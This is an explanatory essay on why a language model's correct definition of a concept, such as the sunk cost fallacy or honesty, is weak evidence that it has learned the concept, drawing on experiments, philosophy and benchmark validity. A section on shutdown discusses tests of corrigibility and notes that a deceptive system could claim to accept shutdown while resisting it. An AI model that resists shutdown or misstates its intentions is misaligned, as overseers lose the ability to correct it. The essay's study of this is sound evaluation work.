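# Why a language model's correct definition does not show that it has learned the concept, and how else to test for it

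## What it means to define a concept, to apply it and to be guided by it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A leading model will give a textbook-quality definition of the sunk cost fallacy when asked, but it is less clear how much that answer shows. The model may have learned the concept, so that it could recognize the fallacy in a new story and would take account of it in a decision. Or it may only have reproduced a definition that appeared thousands of times in its training text.

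Developers train a language model in two stages. They first have it guess the next token, a word or part of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can learn little from this task about how a model performs it. The model may memorise stretches of text, track which words tend to follow which, or form something more general. Developers then tune the model by training it on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to their rules of conduct.

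The training text contains definitions of common concepts. Economics textbooks, encyclopaedias, business columns and students' revision cards all explain the sunk cost fallacy, mostly in the same sentence or two and with the same few examples. Bose (2026) notes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that the text also contains detailed descriptions of classic psychology experiments and their expected results. A model that had learned only which words usually follow "the sunk cost fallacy is" would define it well. *Definition recall* means producing a correct definition because similar text was in the training data.

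### The sunk cost fallacy, stated, applied and acted on

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. The sunk cost fallacy is letting it influence a decision about what to do next. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) illustrates the fallacy with two friends who have tickets to a basketball game several hours away. The more they paid for the tickets, the more inclined they are to set out despite a severe snowstorm.

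Applying the concept of the sunk cost fallacy takes more than defining it and giving a stock example. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a factory, needs another $2 million to finish it, and will then own something worth $3 million. Finishing leaves the company $7 million down overall and stopping leaves it $8 million down, so it should finish. The $8 million is spent either way, so the decision depends only on whether the value still to come exceeds the cost still to come. If the finished factory were worth only $1 million, the company should stop. Someone who has learned only the gist of the definition ("don't carry on with a losing project because you have already spent a lot") will wrongly call the decision to finish the $3 million factory a fallacy.

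In an *application task*, a person or a model has to use a concept and gets no credit for describing it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify, produce and edit examples of 32 concepts, including the sunk cost fallacy. The models often failed at these tasks after defining the concept correctly. *Abstracting* a concept means acquiring a rule that sorts new cases correctly, including cases unlike those in the training text.

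Being guided by the concept is different from defining or applying it. A model is guided by the concept of sunk costs if the concept affects its decisions without anyone asking about it, such as when the model has already put effort into a task and must choose what to do next.

Models have done well at avoiding the sunk cost fallacy in clearly specified business problems. Barkett and colleagues cast o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, as an executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions, learns five years later how that division has done, and then splits another $20 million between the two. People in the original study were most likely to invest more when their own choice had done badly. The model gave its chosen division an average of $4.65 million when that division had done badly and $14.41 million when it had done well. Bose found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight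 OpenAI model, in either textbook stories or stories about invented projects.

Models behave differently when the problem looks less like an exercise. Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini deliberate as equals, and the copies stuck with the failing investment in 99.2% of trials. The same model, playing a veteran executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, gave that division 69% of the money on average. The role-play is weaker evidence than it looks, because the character's stock options depended on the declining division, which provided a selfish but forward-looking reason to fund it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a fishing game in which switching to a different animal wiped out the progress so far. GPT-5 stuck to its goals more than people did and filled fewer nets as a result.

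In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a research question about fictional people and organisations, a search tool, and a record of ten search steps already taken. In one version, the steps followed a trail that led nowhere. In the other, which was about the same length, they wandered through irrelevant documents. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after the dead end than after the irrelevant documents, by 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points. This resembles the sunk-cost effect, which in people is often explained partly by a sense of personal responsibility. But it made no detectable difference whether the record described the work as the model's own or somebody else's. The result therefore supports calling the behaviour only "sunk-cost-like", since the models may simply have continued in the direction of the text they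 were given.

All of these models decide differently in different settings while the definition of the fallacy stays the same, so the definition cannot be used to predict a particular decision. A system can also choose correctly without having the concept. A spreadsheet that compares future costs with future benefits never commits the fallacy and has no concept of it. A single correct choice is therefore weak evidence of having the concept. The test is whether the concept makes the right difference across many choices that have little else in common.

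### Honesty, and a man called Daniel

The same distinction applies to principles of conduct, such as honesty. A model can define honesty as not trying to give people false beliefs. It can apply the principle by judging that a seller is dishonest if he describes a car as having "one previous owner" but leaves out that the owner was a rental company. The seller's description is true, so a cruder definition ("don't tell lies") would miss the dishonesty. Honesty may or may not guide the model's own conduct, for example when it has written a program that still fails two tests and the user asks whether the work is finished.

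People often sincerely endorse a principle that only partly guides how they act. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as the well paid. He argues the point with his uncle and tips generously, yet he defers without thinking to doctors and engineers and talks down to the man clearing tables. On the view that Schwitzgebel labels intellectualism, Daniel believes what he sincerely endorses, and his contrary behaviour is habit or emotional reaction. Schwitzgebel thinks that Daniel must also live that way to fully believe it, and that he is an in-between case because he does so only in part. He defends this account on practical grounds, arguing that we care what people believe largely because we care how they will act and react.

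Intellectualism gives less support than one might expect for attributing beliefs to language models. On this view, Daniel has the belief because he sincerely assents to it, but it is doubtful whether a model's assent is sincere. If a model produces the words "honesty matters" because such words were common in its training data, it may not be endorsing anything that an intellectualist could count as belief.

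### Knowing that and knowing how

The general distinction predates language models. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the idea that acting intelligently consists in first considering some truths and then acting on them. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or what following it would involve.

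Ryle argues that the ability to use what one knows cannot itself be another truth that one knows. Suppose someone who knows the maxims but applies them stupidly also learns when each one applies. He might apply that truth stupidly as well, so he would need yet another, and so on without end. Ryle contrasts the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession". Someone who has memorised a table of distances may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley and yet be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way.

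Philosophers still argue about whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the replies to Ryle. One is that people act on knowledge without stopping to contemplate it, as when somebody turns a doorknob on the way out of a room, so the regress need not start. But a learner who watches a swimmer and is correctly told "that is a way in which you could swim" now knows a truth about how to swim, and may still be unable to swim. Defenders of the knowing-that account usually answer that the learner does not yet grasp this truth in a practical way. So on either account, a model's ability to repeat such a truth is not enough to show that it knows how.

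Ryle's chess player is an imperfect analogy for a language model, though, because a model that explains the sunk cost fallacy to a ten-year-old, then in French, then with a joke, shows skill. Ryle allows for such skill. He says that advising well about conduct takes its own techniques, and that a man may have them without knowing how to behave. So a good definition can be evidence of skill at explaining.

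### Belief as a pattern, and the case for looking inside

If reciting a definition is not enough, one answer is that only the whole pattern of what a system says and does matters. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends a version of this view, comparing believing something to being an extravert. A person counts as an extravert if she reliably acts and reacts in outgoing ways. Her brain produces those tendencies, but a creature with the same tendencies and quite different insides would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes conscious experiences among the tendencies. For machines, where nobody can settle the question of consciousness, he proposes "belief*", which leaves experience out.

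On Schwitzgebel's account, a language model has a belief* if it gives the same answer whenever someone asks, brings the point up where it is relevant, seldom contradicts it, draws the obvious consequences, and does not drop it without new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply first named iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded, correctly, that the answer was cobalt. Newer models make far fewer slips of this kind, but the example shows why a single right answer is weak evidence of a belief* if the model contradicts it in the same reply. The account extends fairly easily to concepts. A model would have the concept of a sunk cost if it sorted cases correctly, noticed the fallacy unprompted, reasoned from the concept, and did all this consistently.

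Researchers can look for such patterns with statistics. A *latent decision pattern* is a regularity that an observer can infer from a model's choices, whether or not the model can state it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded questions to models about each of 500 cases in three fields. In one field the cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, and the model had to estimate the probability, decide whether to order a test, or take or refuse a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about a given patient. For a yes-or-no decision *j* their formula is

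log-odds of "yes" = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × log-odds of *z*

where *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are constants fitted to that question. The formula is simple on purpose. With a flexible enough one, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time where guessing would manage 50%. For weaker models it did much worse. So the capable models' answers hang together, at least about a yes-or-no fact. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, who take up Schwitzgebel's view directly, found stable patterns in models' choices that the models themselves could name only in part.

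Other philosophers hold that no pattern of behaviour, however rich, amounts to understanding. Their standard example is Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a huge stored table. On this view, the machine understands nothing even though it gives the replies a person would give. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look for understanding in a model's internal organisation. One of their examples is a direction in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic raised activity along that direction far above its normal level, the model wrote that it was the bridge, which shows that the internal state affected its replies. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have some of the organisation that understanding requires, alongside memorised fragments and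 shortcuts.

A different objection is that text alone can never supply meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) reply in *The Singleton Fallacy* that "understanding" covers several abilities, and that a system may have some without the others. These abilities include using a word properly in sentences, recognising the thing it refers to, and grasping what a speaker wants.

Test designers can make a lot of progress without deciding which of the two views is right. Blockhead's table would have to be impossibly large, so a real model that keeps answering correctly far from its training text must be doing something other than looking answers up. The two views differ over a model that behaves well by using shortcuts. A strict superficialist would have no objection to it as long as it kept behaving well. Someone who cares about internal organisation would expect it to fail eventually, and would want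 to examine its internals before it did.

### Why developers need to know

The companies that build language models write down principles for them, such as being honest, putting safety first and respecting the user's choices. They then train the model on material meant to instil those principles. A *learned principle* is a general consideration of this kind that training has made a model follow across situations. But training on text about honesty can easily produce a model that talks well about honesty without following it. If the developer asks the model what honesty requires, a good answer doesn't show whether it has learned the principle, because we would expect a good answer in either case.

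The difference shows up in cases where the written principles give no direct instruction, which is where a developer most needs the model to be guided by them. Smolin and Wilder mention this as one reason to study beliefs in models. Some training methods, such as Anthropic's "character training", aim to shape whatever produces the behaviour instead of correcting individual outputs, and a developer who uses them needs a way to tell whether they have worked.

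There is evidence that training can instil something more general than the responses trained on. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training ten models from three families only on the immediate reactions that would follow from one core belief. The models' other choices shifted towards the same belief, and in two of the three areas studied, so did their behaviour outside the questionnaire. The effect depended on presenting the reactions as the model's own replies, so having a model read about a principle may not be enough to instil it.

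## Why a correct definition is weak evidence that the concept was learned

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A correct definition from a language model barely passes this test, for the following reasons:

1. Through definition recall, a model will usually define a common concept correctly even if it has not abstracted it.
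2. A model that has abstracted the concept will usually define it correctly too.
3. A correct definition therefore does little to show whether the model has abstracted the concept.

Teachers often ask for definitions because they assume that a pupil who does not understand a concept, such as sunk costs, will probably define it incorrectly. If this holds for pupils but not for models, the same correct definition can be good evidence that a pupil understands the concept and poor evidence that a model does.

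### What an exam assumes about the people who sit it

Mancoridis and colleagues express the teacher's assumption formally. They start with *X*, the set of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to a concept. For the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, *X* contains possible definitions of a haiku as well as poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*∗, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones, such as one in which the middle line has eight syllables.

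A keystone is then a minimal set of strings *S*, drawn from *X*, for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*∗(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*∗

A person who gets everything in *S* right must have the correct interpretation. A definition is often a keystone by itself. For example, we trust that someone who can clearly define a haiku can also recognise one.

A short exam works only because *F*ₕ, the set of ways people interpret a concept, is small. If *X* contained just 20 strings, there would be 2²⁰ ways to sort them into valid and invalid, which is more than a million, and a correct answer about one string would still leave 524,288. No short exam could narrow these down enough if people might hold any of them. In practice, people hold only a few, and their mistakes are consistent. Someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will state the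 wrong number and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. The mathematics doesn't connect the value of *f* for a definition to its value for a poem, so an exam that relies on this connection is relying on a fact about people.

Models have their own set of possible interpretations of a concept, *F*ₗ, which may differ from the human set, *F*ₕ. A potemkin is a string that a model gets wrong despite getting the whole keystone right. Mancoridis and colleagues' main result is that keystones are a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that exams designed for people are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do.

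The stronger claim does not follow. An exam would work just as well if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or strange ones of their own that always caused a wrong answer somewhere in it. An exam only needs every mistaken interpretation in *F*ₗ to disagree with *f*∗ somewhere in *S*. But asking for a definition can easily fail to meet even this condition. A model might have learned the wording of the definition of a haiku and still judge whether a poem is one by checking for three short lines about nature.

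The framework also simplifies by treating each interpretation as entirely right or entirely wrong, so a poet who miscounts one syllable in a thousand haiku would not have the concept. It also assumes that each person or model has one settled interpretation, but a model may classify the same poem differently when someone rewords the question. A framework that used probabilities would handle both problems better.

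### The argument as a likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that we think it equally likely that a model has or has not learned the rule for a concept, so the probability that it has is 0.5. A model with the rule gives a correct definition with probability 0.98. A model without it can usually recall one, and does so with probability 0.90. If the model then defines the concept correctly, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that it has the rule:

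(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52

The correct definition has hardly changed the probability that the model has the rule. Now suppose we ask a person instead, and a person without the rule would give a correct definition with probability only 0.20. Replacing 0.90 with 0.20 raises the probability that the person has the rule to about 0.83. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the answer with the rule divided by its probability without the rule. This ratio is about 1.09 for the model and 4.9 for the person.

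A wrong definition is more informative. With the same numbers, it lowers the probability that the model has the rule from 0.5 to about 0.17. Asking for a definition is therefore a reasonable way to find models that lack a concept, but not those that have it.

Asking for the definition again adds little evidence. Ten correct definitions would raise the probability that the model has learned the rule to 0.70 if each counted as separate evidence, but a model that has recalled a definition once will probably recall it the next nine times as well. Asking the model to classify new cases is a much better test. Suppose a model that has learned the rule classifies a new case correctly 90% of the time, and a model that hasn't guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. Five correct answers then raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.95, provided that the cases differ enough for each to be a separate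 test.

The 0.90 is a guess, but a high figure is plausible for well-known concepts, since the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested defined 94% of concepts correctly and still often failed to use them. The argument does not apply to a newly invented concept that the model has seen only through examples. The model would have no definition to recall, so 0.90 would be much too high, and a correct definition would be strong evidence that the model had learned the concept.

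*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* suggests why behaviour reveals more about people than about models. Decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed down how a person might arrive at an answer. We also know roughly how attention, motivation and limited memory affect people's performance. We know much less about the strategies that models learn, or how far their answers depend on things like the format of the question, so more explanations fit a model's answer than fit the same answer from a person.

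### When explaining and doing come apart

If a person can explain a procedure, we can usually expect her to carry it out and spot mistakes in it, because these abilities tend to go together in people. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) suggests that in a language model, separate mechanisms may support them. When Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. If someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it used.

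The same reasoning makes failure harder to interpret. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly classified the two words as not rhyming. They call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that there was something behind the definition, because the model could explain the scheme and detect the error. We cannot tell from the model's outputs whether the mechanism for applying the scheme was missing, inactive, or active but outweighed by other mechanisms.

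Researchers trained a small model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always produced legal turns, but it did much worse when they kept forcing the taxi off its route. They concluded that the model had not learned the street map. A later analysis of the model's internals found an accurate map and traced the errors to the mechanism that located the taxi on it.

Users would not care whether a model lacks a concept or has it but misapplies it, but developers should. A model that lacks the concept needs more training data, whereas further tuning may be enough for one that misapplies it. Because a model can have a concept and still misapply it, failing an application task is weaker evidence that it lacks the concept than it seems. Failure is still good evidence that the concept does not reliably guide what the model does.

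### People who recite the rule, and people who cannot state it

Physics teachers have tested the assumption about people, and it holds up less well than one might hope. The Force Concept Inventory has 30 multiple-choice questions about forces, all of which can be answered without calculation. One asks how the forces on a truck and a small car compare when the two collide. According to Newton's third law, the forces are equal.

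In Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, the physicist describes the results of giving a test of this kind to thousands of American undergraduates. After a semester of physics, students could recite the third law and apply it to numerical problems, but many still insisted that a heavy truck exerts the larger force. Hake (1998) cites earlier studies suggesting that traditional lectures taught little conceptual understanding of mechanics, even when the lecturers were talented and popular. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) lists twelve questions in the inventory on which a course made little difference. On one, about the effect of a constant net force, 70% of students were wrong before the course and 55% after.

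The figure of 0.20 is therefore too low for some people. It might suit a passer-by asked in the street for Newton's third law. But among students who have just revised for an exam, those who don't understand the law might still recite it with probability 0.60. A correct recital would then raise the probability that a student understands the law only from 0.5 to 0.62. So people and models differ in degree, and a model resembles a student who has revised every subject. Mazur's students had also solved numerical problems, which shows that an application task can be too easy if it looks like textbook exercises.

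In another respect, the physics research supports Mancoridis and colleagues, because it shows that students' mistakes are few and predictable. *Repeat a physics course more than once* (2021) lists the misconceptions covered by the inventory in a short table, with entries such as "Greater mass implies greater force" and "Motion implies active force". *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) explains that test designers usually build the wrong options from these common misconceptions. A test of 30 questions can therefore be enough for people.

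For the same reason, a high score would be weaker evidence of Newtonian thinking in a model than in a student. The inventory's creators had students in mind when they set 60% as the start of Newtonian thinking and more than 85% as confirmation of it. A model could have a misconception that no student has ever had, and none of the inventory's wrong options would reveal it. It could also recall some of the answers instead of working them out. *Observations on teaching first-year physics*, for example, describes the truck question and explains why the usual answer is wrong.

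People can also learn a rule without being able to state it, which the psychologist Arthur Reber called implicit learning. In the 1960s he asked people to memorise strings of letters that fitted an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters could follow which. He told them only afterwards that there were rules, then asked them to pick out the new strings that obeyed them. They did clearly better than chance, although they could say little about the rules.

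Later researchers doubted that Reber's subjects had abstracted the grammar, because someone who only remembered which pairs and triples of letters were common would also do well. People raise the same objection about language models. Everyday speech gives a clearer example of people using a rule they can't state. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and would not say "a red big balloon", but few of them can give the rule for ordering adjectives. A test that required a definition would fail most people who use the rule correctly, so for concepts like this, the 0.98 is far too high for people.

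### What a model says about being switched off

Researchers can make the same mistake with statements other than definitions. In AI safety, *corrigibility* means accepting correction, including being shut down. In 2023 a writer on the forum LessWrong posted a conversation in which a user told GPT-4 that they needed to shut it down to adjust its goals, and asked if that was OK. The model agreed and said it would not resist.

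Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, objected to calling a model's replies about shutdown a demonstration of corrigibility. Nobody in the conversation had tried to shut anything down. A user who wanted to do so would press a reset button or stop the program without asking the model. The experiment measured only what the model writes when asked about shutdown.

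Wentworth also described a better test. It uses a system like AutoGPT, a program that turns a language model's text into plans and carries them out. The experimenter lets the system work towards a goal for a while, pauses it, and adds a note to its record of observations saying that the user is trying to shut it down. The experimenter then checks whether the system plans to allow the shutdown and acts on that plan. Wentworth expected that it would, and so objected only to the method.

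In the comments on Wentworth's post, the user TurnTrout replied that the model's words are still evidence, because

P(allows shutdown | says it would) > P(allows shutdown | does not say it would)

TurnTrout accepted that the evidence might be weak. Wentworth answered that researchers should still report what they measured. Psychologists who ask people how often they have done something should write that people *report* having done it, and let readers decide how far to trust the reports. The user tailcalled thought this gave psychologists too much credit, because they draw strong conclusions from surveys all the time. But tailcalled also thought they had a good reason to, since surveys are often the most accurate evidence available. Laboratory experiments are hard to make lifelike, and official records leave out most of what people do.

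Wentworth and TurnTrout can both be right. The inequality implies only that the likelihood ratio is above 1, so the ratio could be 1.09 or 50. The inequality is also an empirical claim and could be false. Another commenter pointed out that a deceptive system could give the same reply, and that the reply would be much better evidence if we knew the system was built so that its words were linked to its actions.

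Training a chatbot to say that it accepts being shut down would make its saying so even weaker evidence that it does, as with statements about honesty. Tailcalled's defence of surveys does not easily apply to chatbots, because psychologists have had far longer to compare what people say about themselves with what they do than researchers have had to do the same for chatbots.

### Correct uses do not fix a rule either

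Correct uses of a concept don't prove that it was learned either, because no finite number of them can establish which rule someone is following. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and has practised it with numbers below 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue beyond 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes that he is going on in the same way. His earlier work fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on".

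In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that this person meant "plus" all along, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

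Someone who adds two numbers might say that she was following the rule of counting two heaps together, but then the sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting". How she would answer other sums if asked doesn't settle which rule she was following either, because she would make mistakes and some numbers are too large for her to add. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about her alone settles the question, and we say that she can add because her answers agree with other people's often enough. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and many doubt that Wittgenstein held it.

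In Mancoridis and colleagues' notation, *X* is infinite and any exam *S* is finite, so infinitely many wrong interpretations agree with the correct one, *f*∗, on every question in the exam. This is true for people as well as models, but we can ignore "quus" in people because nobody has ever met a person who adds that way.

This is less far-fetched with models. Queloz and Beckmann cite an analysis which found that Meta's Llama-3 did arithmetic with many shortcuts that each worked only for a limited range of numbers. They also describe a version of GPT-2 that researchers had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It did this reliably, but by using which actors' names went with praise in the training data. When the researchers replaced an actor's name with one associated with the opposite verdict, the model often changed its answer.

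To test a model, a tester need only list the wrong rules that training might plausibly have produced and choose cases where those rules give the wrong answer. This does not require refuting Kripke's sceptic. For sunk costs, the half-built factory that was worth finishing is such a case, but a stock example about an expensive theatre ticket is not. No such list is ever complete, so passing shows only that the model is not following any of the wrong rules on the list.

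Looking inside a model can rule out some explanations of its correct answers. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that does ordinary sums and also works out which month comes eight months after June, which is hard to explain if the model has only memorised answers for each task. This would not satisfy a committed sceptic, because Kripke argues that a machine's workings do not settle which rule it follows either. Machines are finite and can break down, so we need some other way to decide which of their outputs are errors.

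### What follows for benchmarks

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. It has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the property it was meant to measure. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined that property, but nearly half of those definitions were for properties whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10%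 of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

In addition, 38.2% of the benchmarks took material from human exams or other existing sources, which is where the keystone problem arises in practice. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its designers choose numbers that are easy to handle. This hardly matters for people, who can usually multiply large numbers too if they have time. Bean and colleagues point out that it matters for language models, which struggled with larger numbers. The exam doesn't test for this weakness because its designers had no reason to.

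Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But people usually rely on models for something other than answering exam questions.

Personality questionnaires show how badly a test made for people can work on language models. They often include opposing statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports results from Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for people but between +0.61 and +0.81 for models, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias, a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the statement's content,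 accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

The usual checks may not reveal that a questionnaire works differently for language models than for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models in which a standard measure of consistency gave good results despite this difference. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes comparing a model's score with its behaviour in realistic tasks.

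Another possible remedy is to combine many benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that many flawed measurements together can estimate an ability better than any one of them. But larger models do better at almost everything, so a simple statistical summary of the scores mostly measures size. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method.

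Combining tests removes only the errors that differ between them. If ten benchmarks all reward a model for recalling definitions, their average will measure recall very precisely. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately, which in this case would mean one score for defining a concept and another for using it. They also recommend keeping some questions private and checking whether a model's errors are related to the property the test is meant to measure.

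Bean and colleagues apply these standards to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more wary of treating it as a test of logical reasoning. By the same standard, asking for definitions is a good test of whether a model can define things, but weaker evidence that it has learned the concepts.

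## Experiments that ask for a definition and then for its use

The most direct way to test whether a correct definition reflects understanding is to ask a model for one and then give it tasks that require the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues did this with seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers.

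The 32 concepts came from three fields. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and slant rhyme (near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The other eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy.

### How the potemkin benchmark works

Each model defined each concept once, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves, fairly strictly. A definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. The models still got 94.2% right. The researchers then set three application tasks and looked only at concepts that a model had defined correctly, so every failure on these tasks counted as a potemkin.

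In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For literature and game theory, each concept had ten examples, five true and five false. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions more recent than the models' training data, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory ones. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of a post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as the right answer.

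In the generation task, the model had to write an example that met extra conditions. A literary example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". A story about biases had to show two of them and avoid a third.

In the editing task, the model had to change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. It might have to fill a gap in a haiku, or add one line to a Reddit post to make a bias appear or disappear.

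The paper also gives an example of a simple failure from outside the 32 concepts. GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. The researchers then asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would work, but GPT-4o gave one that didn't.

### What the failure rates mean

Mancoridis and colleagues report overall "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. It is easy to read these as the share of answers that were wrong, but this is true only of generation and editing. A model that guesses in a yes-or-no task will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification rates to make guessing equal 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the classifications were wrong. (The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44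 for classification, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

Doubling the error rate is reasonable if a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the examples and guesses the rest. It will then get (1 − *k*)/2 of all the examples wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − *k*, the share on which it guessed. On that assumption, the models were guessing on 55% of the examples. But a model may also be consistently wrong about some examples, and then the doubled figure is not the share on which it guessed. Doubling also makes classification look harder for the models than generation, although they made fewer mistakes at classification.

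*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the doubling for making the numbers look bigger. The writer then halves the rates for all three tasks, to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. Only the classification rate should be halved, because the researchers state that they doubled only the classification figures. Their results support this. Gemini 2.0 has a failure rate of 1.00 for generation in game theory, with a standard error of zero, so it failed every time. If that rate had been doubled, Gemini would have failed half the time and the standard error could not have been zero. The models therefore failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks, twice as many as the post suggests.

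The rates also differ greatly between fields. The table below gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, without the doubling.

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were best at classifying in game theory, but they were also by far the worst at generating examples there. They were best at generating examples of biases. The gap between classifying and generating in game theory would be odd if the benchmark measured only whether a model had learned each concept, so the generation tasks in game theory probably test something else as well.

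One of these tasks was to invent a game with a given mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. This is a situation in which the players choose at random, with certain probabilities, and neither can do better by changing those probabilities. Suppose Player 1 must take her first action with probability 0.3. Player 2 will choose at random only if both of his actions pay equally well on average, so his payoffs must satisfy

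0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.3*c* + 0.7*d*

where *a* and *b* are what his first action pays against each of Player 1's two actions, and *c* and *d* are what his second action pays. The model has to find numbers that fit, such as *a* = 9, *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 6. A student could understand the equilibrium perfectly well and still slip up here. A failure may therefore be a failure of algebra, especially for a model that answers without working the problem out first.

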